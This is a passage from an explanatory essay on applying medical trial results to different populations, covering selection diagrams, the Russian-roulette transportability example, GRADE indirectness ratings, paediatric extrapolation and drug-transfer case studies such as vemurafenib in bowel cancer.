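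Variables that the treatment affects, such as the marker, require extra steps to handle. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give a procedure that covers these too, and they prove that it is *complete*, meaning that it finds a correct formula whenever the diagram and data permit one. If it finds none, no other method can get an answer from the same diagram and data. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data-Fusion in Econometrics*, explain that the analyst must then make stronger assumptions. Completeness does not guarantee that the diagram itself is correct.

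The smallest diagram with no formula has a treatment, an outcome, a hidden cause of both, and a selection node on the outcome:

```
treatment → outcome ← S
treatment ← hidden trait → outcome
```

Bareinboim and Pearl prove this by constructing two models that fit all the available data equally well but give different answers. The models can be told as a story in which half of all people have a hidden trait. When free to choose, people with the trait take the treatment and everyone else avoids it. In the source, people get a headache only when they do the opposite of what they would have chosen. Observers there see no headaches, but in a trial half of each group gets one.

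Observers find that everyone in the target population has a headache. One explanation is that the rule is reversed there, so people get a headache when they follow their own choice. Treating everyone would then leave 50% with headaches. The other explanation is that something in the target population gives everyone a headache whatever they do, so treating everyone would leave 100% with headaches. Both explanations fit the source trial and the observations in both populations perfectly, so more data of the same kinds wouldn't show which is correct.

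Other kinds of data can:

- A trial in the target would answer the question directly, with no need for a transfer.
- Measuring the hidden trait in the target would let researchers compare treated and untreated people who are alike in that respect. This works only if some people act against type, which nobody in the story does.
- Measuring what S stands for may turn an impossible transfer into a simple correction. If the populations differ in air pollution, the diagram becomes S → pollution → outcome, and researchers can re-weight by pollution if the source includes places as polluted as the target.

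An analyst may also know something about how the causes combine, which arrows can't express. That possibility led to a public argument.

### Should we carry over the risk or the effect?

The epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt objects that selection diagrams rule out too many transfers. Suppose a trial in men finds that homeopathy does nothing for heart disease. Men and women differ in many causes of heart disease, some of them unknown, so S has to point to heart disease. The diagram then doesn't allow even the prediction that homeopathy does nothing for women. In *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine* (2019), Huitfeldt argues for considering what changes the size of an effect and which scale to measure it on.

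The standard diagram method carries over the risk with treatment from one population to another, without comparing it to the risk without treatment. Every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations therefore matters. Doctors usually carry over the treatment's effect instead, so only the factors that modify that effect matter. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) proves that the characteristics researchers must account for depend on both the measure of effect and whether they carry over outcomes or effects.

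*Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* (Cinelli and Pearl, 2020) gives a version of Huitfeldt's best-known example, a trial of Russian roulette. In Los Angeles, 17.5% of people who have to play die during the trial, compared with 1% of those who don't play. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% die. The problem is to predict what percentage would die in New York if everyone there had to play.

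| What stays the same | Value in Los Angeles | Predicted deaths in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 17.5 | 87.5% |
| Odds ratio | 21 | 52.5% |
| Risk difference | 16.5 points | 21.5% |
| Survival ratio | 82.5% ÷ 99% = 0.833 | 20.8% |

The last row is right. The revolver has six chambers, so the game kills a sixth of the 95% who would otherwise have lived, which brings the death rate to 5% + 95% ÷ 6 = 20.8%. An ordinary selection diagram gives no answer, because death rates differ between the cities and the diagram therefore has an arrow from S to death.

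Cinelli and Pearl reply that the diagram was too coarse. Only people's health differs between the cities, and the revolvers are the same. They give health and bad luck separate nodes, put S on health alone, and add the rule that a person dies if either one kills them. In both cities, then, the game kills the same share of the people who would otherwise have survived, which gives an answer of 20.8%.

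So Huitfeldt was right that the transfer is sound and that the usual diagram doesn't show this. A better diagram can justify the transfer, as Cinelli and Pearl argued, though they had to add the "either one" rule to do so. Pearl and Bareinboim had already said in 2014 that their results were a worst case and that assumptions about how causes combine would permit more transfers.

Transferring a trial result is harder for a drug than for Russian roulette, because a drug may save some people and kill others. If roulette could also save people who would otherwise die, the Los Angeles trial would only place the death rate among New York players between 16.8% and 20.8%. The range is narrow because the two cities' ordinary death rates are close. A second trial in another city can remove the uncertainty. Suppose a Chicago trial finds that 25% of players and 10% of non-players die. The results of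 both trials are then possible only if the game saves nobody and kills a sixth of those who would otherwise live.

A second trial can also expose a bad assumption. If 5% of Chicago's non-players had died, the same equations would give a probability of −1.03 that the game saves someone, which is impossible, so the three cities could not all share the same mechanism. Someone with two source studies that have different baseline risks can therefore learn more by solving these equations than by averaging the results.

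Huitfeldt and co-authors later turned the idea into a rule for treatments in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021). Suppose each person either has or lacks a biological "switch", perhaps a gene, that makes the treatment work on them. Under certain assumptions about how common the switches are and how they act, the risk ratio stays the same across populations if the treatment lowers the risk, and the survival ratio stays the same if it raises the risk. They concede that this model will rarely describe reality perfectly.

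The rule makes a large difference for side effects. Suppose 1% of people on placebo have an allergic reaction and 2% of people on a drug do. A patient with a severe peanut allergy already has a 10% risk. Carrying over the risk ratio predicts that the drug doubles this to 20%. Carrying over the survival ratio, 98% ÷ 99%, predicts 10.9%, which is much more believable if the drug allergy has nothing to do with peanuts. An AI model that multiplies every risk by the published risk ratio will exaggerate harms like this for high-risk patients.

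The survival ratio could also be too low for the woman with the broken hip, and so could the other ratio, if weak kidneys make her bleed more easily on enoxaparin.

### From the formula to an estimate

Re-weighting takes one line of arithmetic when there is one characteristic and two groups. *Use of transportability methods for real-world evidence generation* describes the methods researchers use for real populations, which differ in many characteristics at once.

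*Weighting* counts each participant more or less heavily so that the trial resembles the target. In the first example, each young participant counts as 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43 of a person and each old one as 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33. The result is again 4.4 points, but it is less precise because it now depends mostly on the 30% of participants who are old. A trial of 1,000 people weighted this way is about as precise as an unweighted trial of 570.

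Researchers can use the trial data to build an *outcome model*, which predicts people's results from their characteristics, separately with and without the treatment. They then apply both predictions to the people in the target and compare the averages. Some methods combine weighting with an outcome model and give the right answer in large samples if either the weights or the model is correct.

All of these methods require *overlap*, meaning that the source includes every kind of person in the target whose response might differ. If only 2% of participants were old and 70% of the target is, each old participant counts as 35 people, and a few unusual recoveries could decide the result. If no participants were old, no weight could represent old people. The Heart Protection Study had no participants with severe kidney disease, so re-weighting can't make it resemble people on dialysis. An outcome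 model would still produce an equally precise-looking figure for them by extending the trend from people with healthier kidneys.

The treatment also has to be the same in both places, and the sample from the target has to represent everyone the question is about. Researchers sometimes have records only for people who already take the drug. *Selection on treatment in the target population of generalizability and transportability analyses* (2022) argues that the standard methods then don't estimate a meaningful effect. Restricting the target sample to users brings back the influence of people's reasons for taking the drug, which the trial had removed by randomising.

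The hardest requirement to check is that researchers have measured every effect modifier that differs between the populations. They can't test this with the data they have, but they can use a *sensitivity analysis* to work out how strong an unmeasured modifier would have to be to change the decision.

Suppose nobody recorded frailty in the first example. Frail people benefit less from the treatment than others of the same age, and frailty is more common in New York even after accounting for age. The true benefit in New York is then 4.4 points, minus the loss of benefit in frail people multiplied by how much more common they are:

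| Benefit lost by frail people | Frailty 10 points more common | 30 points more common | 50 points more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 8 points | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 12 points | 3.2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |

If the side effects outweigh any benefit below 2 points, three of the nine combinations would change the decision. In all three, frailty is much more common in New York and removes a large part of the benefit. Someone who knows the two cities can judge whether that is plausible more easily than whether "unmeasured differences" might exist. The calculation assumes that frail people lose the same number of points at every age and in both cities.

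### Checking the predictions

The best test of these methods is to predict a result in the target and then compare the prediction with a trial there. Cinelli and Pearl did this with three trials of vitamin A for preventing deaths in young children. Two were in Indonesia, in Aceh and West Java, and one was in Sarlahi, Nepal. Without the vitamin, about 1.1% of the children died in Aceh, 4.6% in West Java and 1.5% in Sarlahi.

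The Aceh trial and West Java's death rate without the vitamin gave a prediction that 96.7% of treated children in West Java would survive. The actual figure was 96.8%. The Aceh and West Java trials together gave a prediction of 98.9% for Sarlahi, which matched the actual figure.

These results are encouraging, but the first is a weaker test than it looks, because its 95% interval for survival, 95.6% to 97.5%, is consistent with anything from a 4% to a 45% reduction in deaths. The prediction for Sarlahi was more precise, and its interval of 98.7% to 99.1% excludes the 98.5% who survived without the vitamin. But Cinelli and Pearl made both predictions decades after the trial results came out, and the three trials had similar results anyway, with vitamin A reducing deaths by 27% in Aceh, 30% in West Java and 29% in Sarlahi.

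The West Java prediction also assumed that the vitamin killed nobody. Under that assumption, the method amounts to carrying over the risk ratio for death, so the prediction's success supports the usual presumption of a constant relative effect as much as it supports the diagram. The diagram is useful because it shows when that presumption should fail. Cinelli and Pearl warn against using the result where few children die of measles or diarrhoea, the diseases through which the vitamin is thought to act, because other causes of death would break the condition that justified the transfer.

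Checks like this are rare because the methods are little used in medicine. *Use of transportability methods for real-world evidence generation* searched for studies up to July 2023 that applied these methods to patients in ordinary care, and found six. One used records of people with rheumatoid arthritis to estimate the safety of a class of anti-inflammatory drugs in people with eczema. Only two of the six discussed all the assumptions, and only one examined whether they were likely to hold.

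In *Transportability of patient outcomes from a US clinical trial to real-world populations*, Gupta, Chan and colleagues (2024) planned a broader test. They would adjust the survival results of an American lung cancer trial to match patients in the United States, Germany, France, England and Japan, then compare these predictions with how long patients there had actually lived. All the comparison patients had taken the drug nivolumab, so a good match would show that researchers can predict survival on nivolumab, but not that they can predict how much difference the drug makes.

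### Does the diagram assume what is in doubt?

A sceptic can object that the diagram only restates the problem. The person on dialysis wants to know whether their heart disease responds to a statin as other people's does. To use the diagram, they first have to decide whether S points to death, which is nearly the same question. Khosrowi makes a related complaint that economists' methods for transfers need so much knowledge of the target that they fall into the extrapolator's circle.

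Pearl and Bareinboim agree that the method demands a lot of knowledge, more than drawing a diagram of one population does. They defend it by criticising the usual alternative, which is to list *threats*, the things that could go wrong when a result is applied in a new place. Researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because listing threats makes them look careful, while stating an assumption invites criticism. Pearl and Bareinboim want them to state *licences* instead, meaning the assumptions that would justify the transfer if true.

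A causal diagram is useful because it can justify a transfer under a finite set of assumptions. A critic can then challenge those assumptions one at a time by naming a variable the diagram leaves out. A list of threats never shows when a transfer is justified, because there is always another threat to add.

The method also avoids the strict form of Khosrowi's circle. In the first example, we need to know only that the treatment helps young people equally in New York and Los Angeles, not how much it helps those in New York. Observing New Yorkers could not show how much it helps them if hidden causes affect who takes the treatment.

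But the evidence that a mechanism is the same in both cases has to come from outside the diagram, usually from comparisons like the one that showed rats are a better guide than mice for aflatoxin. It is therefore safest to start with a selection node on every variable and remove one only when there is evidence that the variable's mechanism is the same.

For the person on dialysis, an S node pointing to age is easy to handle because the trials included people of many ages. One pointing to cholesterol is also manageable because blood tests show how cholesterol responds. One pointing to death is the obstacle, but as in the roulette example, we can split the outcome. Deaths from blocked arteries and deaths from other heart disease get separate nodes, and S points only to the latter. If a statin prevents 17% of deaths from blocked arteries and no other heart deaths, and blocked arteries cause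 a third of heart deaths among people on dialysis, the drug would prevent about 6% of their heart deaths.

The 17% comes from the Heart Protection Study, but the one-third share is invented. Even with the real share, someone would have to justify leaving S off deaths from blocked arteries. Kidney failure deposits calcium in artery walls, which is a reason to doubt that choice. A trial in people on dialysis would be the most direct test.

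## Rating the evidence for indirectness

Guideline panels regularly have to judge how much confidence to place in a result borrowed from a different case. Many use GRADE, which sorts the evidence for each outcome into four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Raters then lower the level for flaws in the studies (risk of bias), too little data (imprecision), results that disagree (inconsistency), missing unpublished studies (publication bias) or a mismatch between the question and the available studies (*indirectness*). The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* also lists reasons to raise the level, such as a very large effect.

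Reviewers often match their wording to the level of certainty. *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization* includes a typical key, in which a treatment "increases" or "decreases" an outcome at high certainty, "probably" does so at moderate certainty, "may" do so at low certainty, and has an uncertain effect at very low certainty. By this standard, an AI model that writes "statins reduce deaths in people on dialysis" is expressing high certainty. If its evidence comes from people with working kidneys, "probably" or "may" is likely to be more accurate.

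The certainty level usually applies to the claim that an effect is on one side of a threshold, not to the exact figure. Moderate certainty that a drug increases bleeding therefore does not mean moderate certainty that it triples bleeding.

### How likely the effect is to differ

Raters first compare the target PICO with the PICO of the studies. A mismatch does not lower the rating by itself. For each substantial difference, raters judge how likely it is that the size of the effect would also differ substantially. The more likely this is, the stronger the case for lowering the rating by one level, or occasionally by two. Guyatt and colleagues give a rough idea of how often each part of the question should lead to a lower rating:

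| What differs | Likelihood of lowering the rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Low | Relative effects are usually similar across populations |
| Intervention | Intermediate | It depends on the biology and on how large the difference is |
| Comparison | Substantial, for new drugs where an effective treatment already exists | A new drug may beat a placebo or an outdated treatment but not the best one |
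| Outcome | High, for surrogates | Treatments that improve a surrogate have often failed to help patients |

Guyatt and colleagues rank population last among the sources of indirectness because real differences between groups of patients are uncommon, at least among the people trials enrol. Most people would expect population to matter most, since the first thing they notice is that the participants were not like them.

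Whether to lower the rating also depends on how the raters found the evidence. If they search for direct evidence, some of the trials they find will have patients who are a little older than the target population or have different additional illnesses, but these differences usually don't lower the rating. If there is no direct evidence, or its certainty is low or very low, raters may look for studies of a different condition, and must then always consider lowering the rating. Some problems, such as surrogate outcomes, poor comparators and participants who did not take the treatment, can be serious in evidence from either kind of search.

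This distinction is best used as a rule of thumb, because what a rater was searching for can't change what a drug does. It works because a search for direct evidence mostly finds studies that differ only slightly from the question. Someone reading an AI answer doesn't know how the model searched, but they can ask whether a search for their own question should have found the study. A search for trials in people with broken hips should not return the son's trial of planned operations, so he should consider lowering its rating by a level, from high to moderate if the trial has no other problems. He can keep the same best guess about the relative effect but with less confidence.

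Indirectness is easy to confuse with inconsistency. If some trials enrolled older people and others enrolled younger people, raters can check whether the results differ. *Core GRADE 3* (2025) asks them to state in advance which differences they expect and in which direction, and to give more weight to comparisons made within a single trial. If a difference is credible, they rate the evidence for each group separately. If all the trials enrolled younger people, raters have no results for older people to compare and must reason from mechanisms or similar conditions, which Guyatt and colleagues consider less secure. It is therefore worth asking a model whether any trial included people like those in the question and reported their results separately.

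### Using warfarin trials to judge heart valves

The dialysis patients who needed a new heart valve show how a rating works in practice. Kim, Belley-Côté and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanical versus bioprosthetic valves in chronic dialysis*, had two sources of evidence on whether mechanical valves, which require lifelong blood thinners, cause more bleeding than tissue valves:

| | Direct evidence | Indirect evidence |
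|---|---|---|
| Population | Dialysis patients | People in the general population |
| Comparison | Mechanical or tissue valve | Warfarin or placebo |
| Studies | 16 observational studies, 3,548 patients | 5 randomised trials, 2,786 patients |
| Ratio of bleeding rates (95% interval) | 2.46 (1.41 to 4.27) | 2.99 (1.46 to 6.13) |
| Reasons for lowering the rating | Risk of bias, publication bias | Indirectness |
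| Certainty | Very low | Moderate |

In the observational studies, about 62 of every thousand patients with tissue valves had a bleed. Applying the indirect ratio of 2.99 to that figure, mechanical valves would cause about 123 more bleeds per thousand patients, with an interval from about 29 more to 318 more. The evidence therefore gives much better support for saying that mechanical valves probably increase bleeding than for any particular estimate of the increase.

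Kim and colleagues lowered the rating only for indirectness, but another rater could reasonably have lowered it again for inconsistency, which would have made it low. By one standard measure, about three quarters of the variation among the five warfarin trials reflected real differences rather than chance. The second reduction would be harder to justify if all the trials found more bleeding and their results differed only in how much.

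Their reason for lowering the rating is also debatable. They believed that the ratio of 2.99 understated the danger because dialysis patients already bleed more easily, but a higher baseline risk doesn't show that the ratio is higher. And if the trials did understate the danger, the conclusion that warfarin increases bleeding would be more secure.

Guyatt and colleagues use this kind of reasoning for trials of two kidney cancer drugs, sunitinib and interferon-alfa. Patients whose cancer got worse on interferon-alfa could switch to sunitinib, which would tend to hide any advantage sunitinib had. Sunitinib still did better, so there was no need to lower the rating for the claim that it is better. If the two groups had done equally well, nobody could have known whether interferon-alfa was as good or whether switching to sunitinib had made up the difference. Considering which way the mismatch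 would push the result therefore helps in deciding whether to lower a rating.

More recent studies of dialysis patients have not settled the valve question. CTSNet (2026), a website for heart and chest surgeons, summarises a Korean study of 765 patients in which those with mechanical valves had significantly more major bleeding. In *Long-term outcomes of mitral valve replacement in dialysis patients*, which covered only the mitral valve, major bleeding was similar with both types of replacement valve. Neither study assigned valves at random, so the warfarin trials are still useful.

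### Why harms carry over better than benefits

Trials in rare diseases are often too small to measure side effects, but doctors may have given the same drug to many people with a more common disease. Guyatt and colleagues advise against assuming that the drug's benefits will be similar in both diseases, because a benefit depends on what is wrong with the patient. Side effects often depend mainly on the drug, so raters may lower the certainty of the evidence for harms by only one level, or not at all.

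For example, guideline writers used evidence on the harms of steroids in other inflammatory conditions when considering steroids for thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare clotting disorder. Other reviewers pooled steroid trials in sepsis, pneumonia and acute lung failure to estimate side effects more precisely than the trials in any one condition allowed.

Evidence about side effects in one group of patients applies to another only if the new patients are about as vulnerable as the old ones. The elderly people who took benoxaprofen were more vulnerable. For someone on dialysis, a list of side effects from healthier people may include the right harms but understate them, especially if the kidneys normally remove the drug.

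A treatment's benefit can disappear even when the patients seem the same. People infected with omicron could match the participants in the covid-19 antibody trials in age, sex and health, but the WHO's panel considered those trials only very indirect evidence for these patients because the virus was different.

Low certainty alone would not have justified the panel's strong recommendation against the drugs, because it only means not knowing whether a treatment works. The panel also had laboratory results that gave it reason to expect the drugs wouldn't work. Strong recommendations based on weak evidence are not always so well justified. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 121 of 357 recommendations in hormone-disease guidelines from 2005 to 2011 were strong despite low-quality evidence, and that investigators found no compelling justification for 33 of those 121.

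### When a study measured something else

A narrowed mitral valve makes the heart work harder. Doctors can widen the valve through a thin tube or by surgery, and patients want to know which procedure better prevents symptoms of heart failure in the long term. A review that Guyatt and colleagues describe found six trials with 458 patients, but none measured long-term symptoms. The trials instead measured the area of the valve opening after 30 months, because patients with larger openings usually have fewer symptoms.

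The procedures differed by 0.13 square centimetres in mitral valve area, with a 95% interval from 0.09 in one direction to 0.35 in the other. The reviewers labelled the outcome "heart failure symptoms as inferred from mitral valve area" and rated the certainty very low because of indirectness, imprecision and inconsistency. The label is useful because it shows that the symptoms were inferred. An AI answer consisting only of "there is little or no difference in symptoms" would hide that nobody had measured them.

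Surrogates are the main reason to lower a rating by two levels. Kidney failure disturbs the balance of calcium and phosphate in the blood, which may lead to broken bones and heart attacks. Guyatt and colleagues would lower the certainty by two levels if raters predicted fractures or heart attacks from the early trials of some treatments, which measured only the blood levels. They might lower it by only one if the trials had measured bone density or calcium in the heart's arteries, because these are probably better predictors. The size of the reduction depends on how likely a change in the surrogate is to be followed by a change in the outcome.

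Someone on dialysis might find one study showing that statins lower cholesterol in dialysis patients and another, the Heart Protection Study, showing that statins prevent deaths in other people. Even together, these are not direct evidence that statins prevent deaths in people on dialysis, because the first measured cholesterol rather than deaths, and the second was in a different population. For this question, a rater might lower the certainty of the evidence from the Heart Protection Study by one level, or by two if they thought kidney failure was very likely to change the effect.

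### When people don't take the treatment

A trial can also be indirect because many participants did not receive the treatment offered to them. Researchers in Norway, Poland and Sweden randomised more than 84,000 people to be invited or not invited to have a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Participation among those invited ranged from 33% in Poland to over 60% in Norway. Over ten years, the invitation reduced the risk of bowel cancer by 18% (95% interval 7% to 30%), or about two cases per thousand people.

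Those figures can be direct evidence for a health minister who wants to know what a screening programme would achieve, but indirect evidence for someone deciding whether to have a colonoscopy, who wants to know what the examination itself would do. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated that having the examination reduced the risk by 45%, or about six cases per thousand. That estimate is closer to what the patient wants to know but more open to bias, because people who accept an invitation may differ from those who ignore it.

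The reverse can happen with demanding treatments such as exercise programmes. Trials may recruit unusually committed people and give them a lot of support. The results may then be a good guide for someone equally committed, but a poor one for a health service that can't offer the same support.

The comparison can mislead in a similar way. Guyatt and colleagues cite 49 trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Seven of them began enrolling patients after another trial had shown the control group's treatment to be inferior, and companies were the main funders of all seven. Eight trials of newer antipsychotic drugs compared them with a fixed dose of an older drug, haloperidol, that was well above the recommended dose, which made the newer drugs' side effects look milder. If an AI model says that a drug is "more effective" or "better tolerated", the person should check what it was compared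 with and at what dose.

### "No evidence" and "expert opinion"

A model may report that there is no evidence for people on dialysis when only direct evidence is missing. Guideline panels make the same mistake, and Guyatt and colleagues recommend a formal search for indirect evidence whenever direct evidence is missing or weak. One panel found very little evidence on antibiotics for children with an inflamed pancreas, so it looked for evidence from adults and based its recommendation on that, acknowledging that this made it less certain.

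Guidelines can also label indirect evidence "expert opinion". Ponce, Alvarez-Villalobos and colleagues (2017), in *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?*, examined 69 guidelines with 2,390 recommendations, of which 907 carried this label. For 91% of these, the guidelines did not explain the label. Most relied on studies that did not answer the guideline's own question, with 40% relying on randomised trials and 38% on observational studies. None was explicitly attributed to the panel's clinical experience alone.

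Only 2.5% of the 907 recommendations used evidence from a different population, so most of the mismatches seem to have been in other parts of the question. The label "expert opinion" makes it harder to find out where they were, because a reader who sees it has no reason to look for a study. Nagavci (2025) found that medical societies still define and use the label in different ways. *The Semmelweis Framework* proposes a separate class for recommendations based mainly on indirect evidence. Until guidelines do this consistently, someone told that "experts recommend it" should ask which studies the experts used and who took part in them.

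### What other systems add

GRADE users often consider transferability only after they have collected the studies. *The TRANSFER Approach for assessing the transferability of systematic review findings*, by Munthe-Kaas, Nøkleby and colleagues, recommends that reviewers and the people who will use the review agree at the outset on which characteristics of the setting could change the result. The reviewers then collect information on those characteristics from every study and say how concerned they are about each one.

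In the worked example, programmes for homeless people led to fewer days spent homeless than the usual services did. The target is Norway, where homeless people have been without a home for more than four years on average, the usual housing services are good and the climate is cold. The programmes seemed to work slightly less well for people who had been homeless for more than six months, and also when the usual services were good. Munthe-Kaas and colleagues rate each of these as a minor concern.

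Two of the six studies behind the example compared the programmes with high-quality services, but their participants had been homeless for less than four years. Three studies had participants who had been homeless for longer, but the usual services there were poor or absent. High-quality services and longer homelessness both seem to weaken the effect, and no study combined them as Norway does, so two minor concerns could add up to a larger one. Readers can see this only because the reviewers recorded the same characteristics for every study in a table. The son could take the same approach by listing his mother's age, kidney function and type of operation before he looks at any more trials.

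Drug regulators have their own rules for applying evidence from adults to children. The internationally agreed text is the *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024), which the European Medicines Agency and the FDA have both issued as guidance. It drops the older labels of no, partial and complete reliance on adult evidence because similarity is a matter of degree. Companies instead have to compare adults and children on the disease, how the body handles the drug and the response to treatment.

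A GRADE rater who finds a gap in the evidence lowers the rating, whereas the E11A guideline requires the company to name the gap and plan how to fill it. The plan can range from matching adult drug levels to running a randomised trial in children, depending on how much is in doubt. Planning how to fill the gap is also useful for anyone judging advice borrowed from a similar case, since a blood test or a short trial of a drug can sometimes answer the question that led to the low rating.

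E11A also encourages companies to look for a part of the target population to which the result does apply. Most causes of heart failure differ between adults and children, but heart failure from dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens, is similar in both. So a company can use adult evidence for children with that form. But if a drug acts only on a receptor that babies lack for their first six months, nobody should expect it to work at that age.

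Regulators used to consider it unacceptable to apply adult safety evidence to children. E11A now allows it, but calls for considering harms that could not have appeared in adults, such as steroids slowing a child's growth. Such harms are an important exception to the rule that evidence of harm carries over well.

BIO (2022), a trade group for biotechnology companies, complained that the draft of E11A did not make clear whether "similarity of response" meant the outcome under the new treatment or the difference the treatment makes compared with a control. The same distinction underlies the dispute over selection diagrams.

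### Can a rating this subjective be useful?

Two careful raters can reach different levels from the same facts. Older GRADE guidance, reprinted in MAGICapp's *How to rate indirectness*, describes a trial of relaxation training for aggressive behaviour in people with learning disabilities. The training reduced disruptive behaviour at three months, but the reviewers wanted to know about nine months or longer, and the effects of similar treatments had faded by six months. The guidance accepts lowering the rating by either one level or two, since "one could argue for either option". If the trial was otherwise sound, reviewers who lowered the rating by one level would write that the training "probably" has an effect, while those who lowered it by two would write that it "may".

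A strict rule would make raters agree more often, but it could make their ratings worse. *Effects of acute, subacute, and chronic exercise on plasma s-Klotho levels* lowered the certainty by one level if one part of PICO differed and by two if more than one did. Under that rule, a trial with slightly younger patients and a slightly lower dose loses two levels, while a trial that measured blood calcium instead of heart attacks loses one. Guyatt and colleagues would usually do the opposite, because they consider how likely each difference is to matter.

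The better defence of GRADE is that raters have to give their reasons. Anyone can see that Kim and colleagues lowered the rating of the warfarin evidence once, for indirectness, and can redo that step if they disagree. GRADE's developers are also trying to make the judgement more systematic. Guyatt, Eachempati and colleagues (2026) have published *A decision algorithm for assessing indirectness in core GRADE*, and Cochrane (2026), which produces medical reviews, promised "a more analytical and structured approach" in a training session. Raters still have to judge how likely the effect is to differ.

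Four levels are also too few to separate many cases. A small doubt and a fairly large one can both lower the rating by one level, and a rater with several small doubts must either ignore them or lower the rating by a whole level. More levels would help only if raters could tell them apart, which seems unlikely when they already find it hard to choose between lowering a rating by one level and by two.

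The lack of numbers is a more serious weakness. Raters could state how much smaller they think the effect might be in the target and calculate the result. Guyatt and colleagues considered this for surrogate outcomes and left it out of Core GRADE because they expected little gain in rigour. Their decision is reasonable for a panel with dozens of outcomes to rate, especially since the inputs would often be guesses.

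But the calculation may be very useful to one person facing a close decision. Suppose a dialysis patient would accept a mechanical valve if it caused 50 extra bleeds per thousand patients, but not if it caused 100. The warfarin trials' ratio of 2.99 implies about 123, so the patient would refuse the valve. If the true ratio for dialysis patients were 1.7, the valve would cause about 43, and the patient should accept it. Moderate certainty that bleeding increases is consistent with both figures, so the patient also needs to ask how far below 2.99 the ratio could plausibly be.

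## Comparing the case with transfers that failed and transfers that held

Borrowed advice rated as moderate certainty can still be wrong. Past transfers that researchers later tested in the target can show how. For each one, it helps to know the source evidence, why people expected it to carry over, what the test found, which difference between source and target decided the result, and whether anyone could have known about that difference beforehand. The cases below are famous mostly because their results surprised people, so the share that failed does not indicate how often transfers fail.

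### The same mutation in a different cancer

About half of skin melanomas have a mutation in the BRAF gene that leaves a growth signal permanently switched on. The drug vemurafenib blocks the mutant protein. *Advances in Personalized Targeted Treatment of Metastatic Melanoma and Non-Invasive Tumor Monitoring* describes a trial in 675 people with advanced melanoma and the most common form of the mutation, V600E. Tumours shrank substantially in about 48% of those on vemurafenib and 5% of those on chemotherapy.

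Some bowel cancers have the same mutation. It seems to help start the cancer, and in the laboratory vemurafenib had stopped bowel cancer cells from growing. In *Phase II Pilot Study of Vemurafenib*, Kopetz, Desai and colleagues (2015) gave the drug to 21 people with advanced bowel cancer and the mutation. One responded (5%, 95% interval 1% to 24%), and the cancer typically got worse within about two months. The patients had as much of the drug in their blood as melanoma patients did, so poor absorption does not explain the result.

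*Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR* (2012) gives a better explanation. Researchers turned down genes in cancer cells to see which ones helped the cells survive vemurafenib, and found EGFR, a receptor on the cell surface that passes on growth signals. When the drug blocks BRAF in a bowel cancer cell, EGFR becomes more active and switches the growth signal back on. Corcoran reports in *Collaboration in Cancer Drug Trials, 2012 Chabner Colloquium* that drugs of this type shut the signal down completely in melanoma but only briefly in bowel cancer, which has more EGFR.

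This would have been hard to know in advance. Doctors already used drugs against EGFR in bowel cancer, so they knew the receptor mattered there, but experiments on bowel cancer cells had suggested the transfer would work. The explanation is also incomplete. Kopetz and colleagues found no link between the amount of EGFR in a tumour and how the tumour responded, although one response in 21 patients is too few to reveal much.

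The explanation eventually led to a treatment. Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues (2015), in *Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations*, added cetuximab, which blocks EGFR, to vemurafenib, and only one of 26 bowel cancer patients responded. That result alone could reasonably have suggested that the EGFR explanation was wrong. But cetuximab worked better with a newer BRAF drug, encorafenib. According to *EGFR Signaling in Colorectal Cancer*, previously treated patients lived for a median of 8.4 months on this pair of drugs, compared with 5.4 months in the control group. When the FDA (2026) gave full approval to the pair combined with chemotherapy, it reported that adding the pair raised median survival from 15.1 to 30.3 months in previously untreated patients.

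A shared mutation is a better reason to expect a shared response than people usually conclude from this story. A doctor who relied on it would have been wrong about bowel cancer but right about several other cancers. In the trial by Hyman and colleagues, none of the ten bowel cancer patients on vemurafenib alone responded, but 42% of the lung cancer patients did. Lefkovits, McLean and colleagues (2026), in *BRAF-targeted therapy in non-melanomatous BRAF-mutant tumours*, reviewed 36 studies covering more than 14 types of tumour. In studies of a single type of brain, lung or thyroid tumour, between 25% and 67% of patients responded to a BRAF drug alone. Only three of the 36 studies were randomised, but tumours rarely shrink by themselves, so these responses are hard to explain without the drug.

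Imatinib looked like a less promising transfer, but it worked. Researchers developed it for chronic myeloid leukaemia, where it blocks an abnormal protein called BCR-ABL. Gastrointestinal stromal tumours, which grow in the wall of the gut, don't have that protein, but most have a mutation that switches on another protein, KIT, which imatinib also blocks. In 2002 George Demetri and colleagues reported that tumours shrank substantially in 54% of 147 patients, compared with fewer than 5% on earlier chemotherapy.

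Researchers already knew about the KIT mutation and had shown in the laboratory that imatinib stopped the growth of cells from these tumours. But vemurafenib had the same kind of laboratory support in bowel cancer. The tumours that responded to imatinib had no quick way to keep growing despite the drug, and nobody had established that before patients took it. The presence of KIT was not enough for imatinib to work, since the drug did nothing for small-cell lung cancer, whose cells often make KIT but seldom depend on a mutant form of it.

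### Fluids for patients in shock

In shock, the circulation does not supply the organs with enough blood. Doctors commonly respond with a *bolus*, a large amount of fluid given quickly into a vein. Critical Care Reviews traces the use of boluses in children largely to physiology and to practice in well-equipped hospitals. The reasoning is that more fluid in the blood vessels should restore the circulation, and there was no obvious reason for this to work differently in Africa.

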